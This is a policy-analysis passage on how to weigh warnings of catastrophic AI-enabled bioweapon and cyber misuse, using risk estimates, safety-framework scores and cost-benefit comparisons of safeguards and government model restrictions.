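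*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found the same problem across the industry. It scored the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. Phrases like "may consider" also left companies free to decide later whether to pause development.

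The scores reflect a particular view of good practice. Stelling and most of her co-authors worked at SaferAI, the organisation behind the nine cyber models, and they gave higher scores to policies that state risk as a probability and a severity. They also graded what companies had written, and the companies' actual practice may be better or worse. But the finding about undefined words doesn't depend on the scoring, since anyone can check it by reading the policies.

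There is a reasonable case for stating thresholds in words, because a numerical threshold would look objective even though the outcome depended on who chose the inputs. Suppose a regulator banned any model that added more than 10,000 expected deaths a year. Using Righetti's medians, the AI scenario adds 12,000 and would exceed the limit. With radicalisation rates ten times lower, it adds 1,200 and would be well below the limit. With averages in place of medians, it would be far above it.

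Limits tied to a test score go out of date. In October 2025 the best AI solved 55 percent of the tasks in Cybench, one of the two sets of hacking tests behind the nine cyber models. By July 2026 the best AI solved about 93 percent, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the test as too easy to be informative. A policy written in words can still apply when a test becomes too easy. It also lets a company respond to a danger that no existing test covers, or to intelligence about a group's intentions. Stelling and colleagues concede that such discretion "may be pragmatic" while the science is so uncertain.

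Supporters of numerical estimates reply that vague predictions can't be proved wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model predicting ten times as much cyber damage clearly needs correcting if the damage doesn't rise, while a prediction of "significantly" more damage can't be corrected in the same way. The paper also cites American aviation rules, which require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

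This argument is strong for cybercrime but much weaker for epidemics, which are too rare for anyone to check whether Righetti's estimate is ten times too high. Aviation regulators, by contrast, can learn from millions of flights.

A threshold can be precise without including an estimate of total risk. For example, Righetti's two tests for the AI scenario specify the people in the trial, the time they have, the size of the gain and the score that the judges must give. The ten-point gain is still a judgment, but a company could adopt it without accepting Righetti's guess about how many people would try.

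## How should a claim of catastrophic AI misuse be weighed?

Weighing a warning of catastrophe requires first turning it into a forecast. For Dario Amodei's warning of January 2026, the available estimates suggest a chance of about 3 to 5 percent by the end of 2030, and they could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. That chance is enough to justify spending $1 billion a year on a safeguard that halves the risk but, on the central estimate, not enough to justify spending $100 billion for the same reduction.

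The weighing has six steps:

1. Fix the event and the deadline.
2. Give an absolute yearly probability, because "twice as likely" could mean almost anything.
3. Estimate attempts, success and harm separately.
4. Subtract the risk that would exist without AI.
5. State a range.
6. Name the evidence that would change the estimate.

### What exactly did Amodei predict?

Amodei sees a "serious risk of a major attack" with biological weapons over a few years, but he gives no probability or minimum death toll for such an attack. His phrase "potentially in the millions" describes how many casualties there could be without giving the likelihood of an attack that large. The deadline is also unclear, because the few years could start in January 2026 or whenever models make such an attack widely possible.

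The letter that Amodei and other AI executives sent to Congress in June is even vaguer. The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress* quotes the letter's claim that there is "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons "will meaningfully erode". Barriers can erode without anyone attacking, so even decades without an attack wouldn't prove the claim wrong.

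One testable version of Amodei's warning is that, by the end of 2030, an individual or very small group will deliberately start an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. Righetti models this event. It excludes attacks by organised terrorist groups, which Amodei also worries about, but its death threshold is far lower than the millions he mentions.

The forecast also has to specify which safeguards are in place. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers adopt and how they test them, but his "serious risk" could mean the risk with today's filters or without them. Righetti's figures are conditional on no new safeguards.

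### How likely is a "serious risk"?

Readers could reasonably take "serious" to mean anything from 1 to 50 percent. The last column of this table shows roughly how many people a year would have to spend at least a month trying to make an epidemic virus for each figure to be right, given the success rates in Righetti's AI scenario.

| Chance by the end of 2030 | Yearly chance | Serious attempts a year |
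|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 1 |
| 5% | 1.0% | 5 |
| 20% | 4.4% | 20 |
| 50% | 12.9% | 65 |

Righetti's estimate of 1.05 percent a year comes to about 5 percent over five years. If that's what Amodei means by "serious," his warning is in line with other forecasters' estimates. If he means 20 percent, he has to assume either four times as many attackers or much higher success rates, and he gives no evidence for either.

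Amodei argues that even if the motive for mass killing is extremely rare, "it only has to materialize once", but in Righetti's AI scenario most people who acted on that motive would fail. About one in 90 would release a working virus, and only one release in five would start an epidemic. The resulting chance of at least one release by the end of 2030 is about 25 percent, and the chance of an epidemic is about 5 percent. Two people who agree on all these numbers could still disagree about the risk of a "major attack" if one counts any release and the other counts only epidemics.

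*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber 2026) adds a little new evidence about attempts. It reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases of users who hid their countries while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Righetti's AI scenario implies about five serious attempts a year worldwide, so if all five users wanted to start an epidemic, the scenario probably has too few attackers. But toxins don't spread from person to person, and some of the users may have been scientists in countries where Claude isn't available, or may have worked for governments. Asking for help is also much less than a month of work. Still, the cases show that people seek this kind of help and conceal who they are, which is a reason not to estimate the number of attempts at near zero.

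Some of the risk would exist without AI. Righetti estimates that part at 0.15 percent a year, or 0.7 percent over five years, so AI adds a little over 4 percentage points. Amodei himself describes a weakness that predates chatbots, citing an MIT study in which 36 of 38 synthetic DNA companies filled an order containing the 1918 flu sequence. Righetti cites an industry reply that calls such a test misleading, but if the result is even partly right, an expert attacker could exploit that weakness without AI.

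The range matters more than the central figure. Righetti's 90 percent range for the yearly risk with AI becomes 0.7 to 49 percent over five years. The model's reviewers were more confident, with a median of 3 percent and a range of 0.5 to 15 percent. All these figures assume AI can already coach people through the laboratory work and the planning. Someone who thinks there is only an even chance of that should lower Righetti's 5 percent to about 3 percent. Someone who thinks Righetti's attack rates are ten times too high should lower it to 0.5 percent. Disagreement about what models can do gets most of the attention, but it affects the estimate much less than disagreement about how many people would try.

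### What would change the estimate?

Five years without an epidemic would change the estimate very little, because that outcome is only 1.2 times as likely if the five-year risk is 5 percent as it is if the risk is 20 percent.

Serious attempts should be much more common than epidemics, so we would learn more by counting them. Righetti's rates imply about 13 attempts in five years without AI and 26 with it. If investigators confirmed 100, the risk would be about four times as high as Righetti estimates, unless the people behind the extra attempts were unusually incompetent. A low count would be less informative, because the police and AI companies probably miss most attempts. They could still learn a lot by pooling the cases they find and recording how far each person got.

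A large laboratory trial with current models would also help. If the trial had enough participants to detect a ten-point gain, and science graduates with AI did no better than those without it, most of the added risk in Righetti's scenario would disappear. If they gained 30 points, the estimate should go up, and more so if those who gained most would otherwise have quit in the first month.

### What would a safeguard have to achieve?

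The break-even test for security spending also works for AI misuse, with deaths in place of attacks. At $10 million per life, a safeguard that costs $1 billion a year must prevent 100 deaths a year to break even. If it halves the risk, it breaks even at 200 expected deaths a year. A safeguard that costs $100 billion a year and has the same effect breaks even at 20,000. Both costs are illustrative. Righetti's scenario adds 12,000 deaths a year, which is too few to justify the more expensive safeguard. The cheaper one is worth its cost unless that estimate is more than 60 times too high.

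| Deaths added by AI each year | Where the figure comes from | Value of halving them | Worth $1 billion? | Worth $100 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | Righetti, with attack rates ten times lower | $6 billion | Yes | No |
| 6,000 | Reviewers' medians | $30 billion | Yes | No |
| 12,000 | Righetti | $60 billion | Yes | No |
| 48,000 | Righetti, if AI also helps attackers find new viruses | $240 billion | Yes | Yes |

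The case for the cheap safeguard is stronger than the case against the $100 billion one. Righetti's figure of 12,000 deaths a year is the difference between two medians, and the average could be around 50,000, which would justify the larger expense. But it would be rash to spend that much based on the most extreme results of a model whose main input is a guess.

The assumption that a safeguard halves the risk also needs checking. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers can't control downloadable models. If attackers can switch to a downloadable model that is nearly as good, a filter on a commercial model might remove only 5 percent of the risk. The $1 billion safeguard would then be worth its cost only if the risk were at least 2,000 deaths a year, so it would still be justified at 12,000 but not at 1,200.

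### What do real safeguards cost?

Amodei reports that filters make up roughly 5 percent of the running costs of some of Anthropic's models. At that rate, a company would have to spend $20 billion a year running its models before its filters cost $1 billion a year. Amodei worries that competitors could drop their filters to save money, since no law requires them. A company that did so would keep all of the savings, which are small next to the possible harm, but would suffer hardly any of that harm itself.

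The 5 percent doesn't include harmless requests that the filters block by mistake. Most of these mistakes probably do little harm. If filters wrongly blocked a million scientific questions a year and each block wasted $20 of a researcher's time, the total loss would be $20 million. The larger loss would come from the few projects that people delay or abandon because of the blocks.

Those projects may be valuable. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) cites a Google DeepMind researcher who said the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also create a bioweapon. The Belfer Center lists faster drug discovery, better mRNA design and individualised cell therapies among the benefits of combining AI with biotechnology, but rates the security risk as equally severe. Neither source gives a figure for how much research safeguards prevent.

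We can at least calculate how much lost research would matter. If a $1 billion safeguard delayed treatments that would have saved 100 lives a year, its cost would rise by another $1 billion at $10 million per life. It would then break even at 400 added deaths a year from misuse instead of 200. If misuse would add 12,000 deaths a year, the safeguard would be worthwhile unless the delays led to at least 5,900 deaths a year. A rule that kept most biologists from using the best models might cause that many, but a filter that blocks a narrow set of questions about dangerous viruses probably wouldn't.

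The clearest examples of delay come from US government restrictions. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that disclaimed any licensing requirement for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the government had approved a wider release. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

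Anthropic's customers lost the models for 19 days, and OpenAI's waited at least 12. If the 19 days cost Anthropic and its customers $500 million (an invented figure), the withdrawal would have had to prevent 50 expected deaths or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks to justify that cost. Cyberattacks were the more relevant danger, because Mythos's hacking ability had alarmed the government. The withdrawal may have prevented that much harm, but Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that it rested on no formal testing and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. Outsiders have no stated estimate of the risk to compare with the cost.

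The secrecy continued after the models came back. Conner notes that the administration hasn't published its framework for new models, so it is unclear which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Companies that can't tell whether a rule applies to them may delay releases that nobody would have blocked.

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that release limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, but it gives no figure for either effect. If customers moved to foreign models with weaker filters, the limits would do more economic harm and also remove less risk.

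Restrictions on AI models also carry a risk of political abuse, which doesn't appear in any budget. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but fears that a president could block one company's model while approving a favoured competitor's. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Disclosure would be the most useful of these for weighing the harms of a restriction, because the government would have to say what danger it had found. Amodei, who favours regulation, also warns that overly prescriptive laws can lead to time wasted on tests that don't improve safety.

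### How far should the terrorism record discount AI estimates?

The old forecasts were too high, but we can't tell from the record by how much. If we extend the five-year averages from Lugar's 2005 survey over twenty years and treat the four kinds of attack as independent, we would expect about 3.8 attacks, but none happened. This table shows how likely it was that there would be no attacks if the experts' rates were too high by various factors.

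| Experts' rates were | Chance of no attack in 20 years |
|---|---|
| Correct | 2% |
| 2 times too high | 15% |
| 5 times too high | 47% |
| 10 times too high | 69% |
| 100 times too high | 96% |

The quiet years favour a tenfold discount over no discount by about 30 to 1, but a hundredfold discount over a tenfold one by only 1.4 to 1. Dividing AI estimates by a hundred therefore requires other evidence.

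One argument for heavily discounting claims of catastrophic AI misuse is that many of the causes of past overestimates of terrorism threats are still present. The people who estimate biological risk are again mostly people who chose to study it, and public warnings still describe vague events. The incentives may be worse than before, because the companies giving the warnings also sell the product. In *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (Portside, 2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asks whether talk of AI wiping out humanity is a ploy to raise a company's value before it sells shares. She doesn't know, and guesses that the truth is somewhere in the middle.

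Evidence about motives also supports a discount. Righetti reports that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State steered their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person, which fits the view that most groups have supporters they don't want to harm. The Covid-19 pandemic showed how much harm a virus could do, but it doesn't seem to have made either group more interested in biological weapons.

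Past failures are weaker evidence for heavily discounting a claim of catastrophic AI misuse if attackers' abilities are changing. In Righetti's scenario, AI increases the number of people who could make and release an epidemic virus about tenfold. Expertise used to spread slowly because each new expert needed years of training, but a company can give a new model to millions of people in a day.

There have also been very few attempts to learn from. Righetti counts about two cases, over 30 years, of science graduates who might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could. A count of two is consistent with a true average of anywhere from about a quarter of a case to seven cases per 30 years. The average may also change over time. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, and one widely reported attempt with a virus could inspire others.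 Groups sometimes overcome their caution about new methods, too. Al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for 9/11 because of its scale and complexity.

Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues that society should build layers of defence before AI-enabled weapons become undeniably advanced or somebody uses one. This is a good reason to start early on defences that take years to build, but the need for time to prepare doesn't make an attack more likely, so it isn't a reason to raise the risk estimate.

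The better AI estimates already include much of the discount. Dividing Righetti's attack rate for science graduates by ten would make it less than a third of the rate in recorded cases, even though the records probably omit many attempts. A threefold discount is easier to defend, because it assumes that the records are complete and that Righetti was wrong to adjust for missing cases. It would lower the estimate of added deaths from 12,000 to about 4,000 a year. Amodei's "serious risk" includes no such adjustment, so a reader who takes it to mean 20 percent or more has good reason to discount it heavily.

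The discount should also apply only to estimates of how often people try and how often they give up, since researchers can test directly whether a model can find the fault in a failed experiment.

For many decisions, the size of the discount doesn't matter. A measure that halves the risk is worth $60 billion a year if the risk is 12,000 added deaths a year, and $6 billion if a tenfold discount lowers that to 1,200. People who apply the discount and people who don't will both adopt the measure if it costs less than $6 billion a year and reject it if it costs more than $60 billion. They need to settle the size of the discount only if the cost falls in between.

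### Does a large enough loss justify any measure?

Anyone can defeat a cost-benefit test by imagining a bigger disaster. Amodei's essay comes close to this in its discussion of mirror life, organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. Other organisms might be unable to digest them, so they could spread without limit and, in the worst case, destroy all life on Earth. According to a 2024 scientific report, mirror bacteria could plausibly be created within one to a few decades. Amodei worries that AI far more capable than that of January 2026 could make this happen sooner. He concludes that the risk, though it might seem unlikely, deserves attention because the consequences are so large.

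At $10 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be valued at $80 quadrillion, hundreds of times the world's yearly output. Eliminating a one-in-a-million yearly chance of that would be worth $80 billion a year, while eliminating a one-in-a-billion chance would be worth $80 million. Nobody has the evidence to distinguish between those two probabilities. Righetti warns that it is hard even to distinguish an event that happens once a century from one that happens once in 10,000 years. The $10 million figure is also meant for small risks and is unreliable here, because no society could pay $80 quadrillion for anything.

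Judging each measure separately removes much of the problem. Each measure should be credited only with the risk it removes, and that amount shrinks as other measures take effect. Suppose a government can buy a series of $1 billion safeguards, each of which halves whatever remains of the 12,000 added deaths. The first saves 6,000 lives a year, the second 3,000 and the sixth about 190. The seventh saves about 94, which is worth $940 million, less than its cost, so the government should stop at six. A bigger disaster would justify a few more safeguards, but not an unlimited number. If the starting figure were a thousand times higher, the government should buy 16.

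The size of a possible catastrophe can also be a reason against restricting AI. AI may help scientists develop vaccines and detect outbreaks, as Amodei hopes. If a restriction cut the yearly chance of one catastrophe by one in a million, but slowed defences enough to raise the chance of an equally bad one by the same amount, the two effects would cancel, however large the loss. People who argue from the size of the loss usually count only the catastrophe they want to prevent.

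It also helps to require evidence for the probability, with a higher standard for more expensive measures. Anthropic added stronger protections to one of its models because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. That is a weak claim and would not justify spending $100 billion a year, but it is enough to justify filters that cost a few percent of the computing bill and that the company can remove if the worry turns out to be mistaken. Supporters of an expensive measure should have to show how the harm would happen and give some evidence for each step. For mirror life, there is a mechanism for harm but hardly any evidence about timing, which supports a cheap precaution, such as declining to fund attempts to create it.

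The money could also be spent on other measures, such as requiring DNA sellers to screen their orders. Screening would reduce the risk from attackers whether or not they use AI, so it applies to all 14,000 deaths a year in Righetti's scenario, not only the 12,000 that AI adds. If it cost an illustrative $100 million a year, it would pay for itself even if it cut that risk by less than a tenth of 1 percent. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* also notes that some sellers already screen voluntarily, so a law should get credit only for the orders that voluntary screening would miss. But in their letter, the executives also ask suppliers to keep records, which would let investigators trace a set of orders that look harmless individually.

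General defences against disease can do better still, because they also work against natural epidemics. Suppose that cleaner indoor air and faster vaccine production cost $10 billion a year and prevent 5 percent of epidemic deaths. If deliberate epidemics kill 14,000 people a year, the programme would save 700 lives, worth $7 billion, which is less than it costs. If natural epidemics kill another 100,000 people a year on average, it would save 5,700 lives, worth $57 billion. Amodei doubts that such defences can stop a fast-spreading attack in time, and he may be right that blocking dangerous help from AI is worth more per dollar at first. But once cheap AI filters are in place, a government with another $10 billion might save more lives by preparing for epidemics in general than by restricting AI further.
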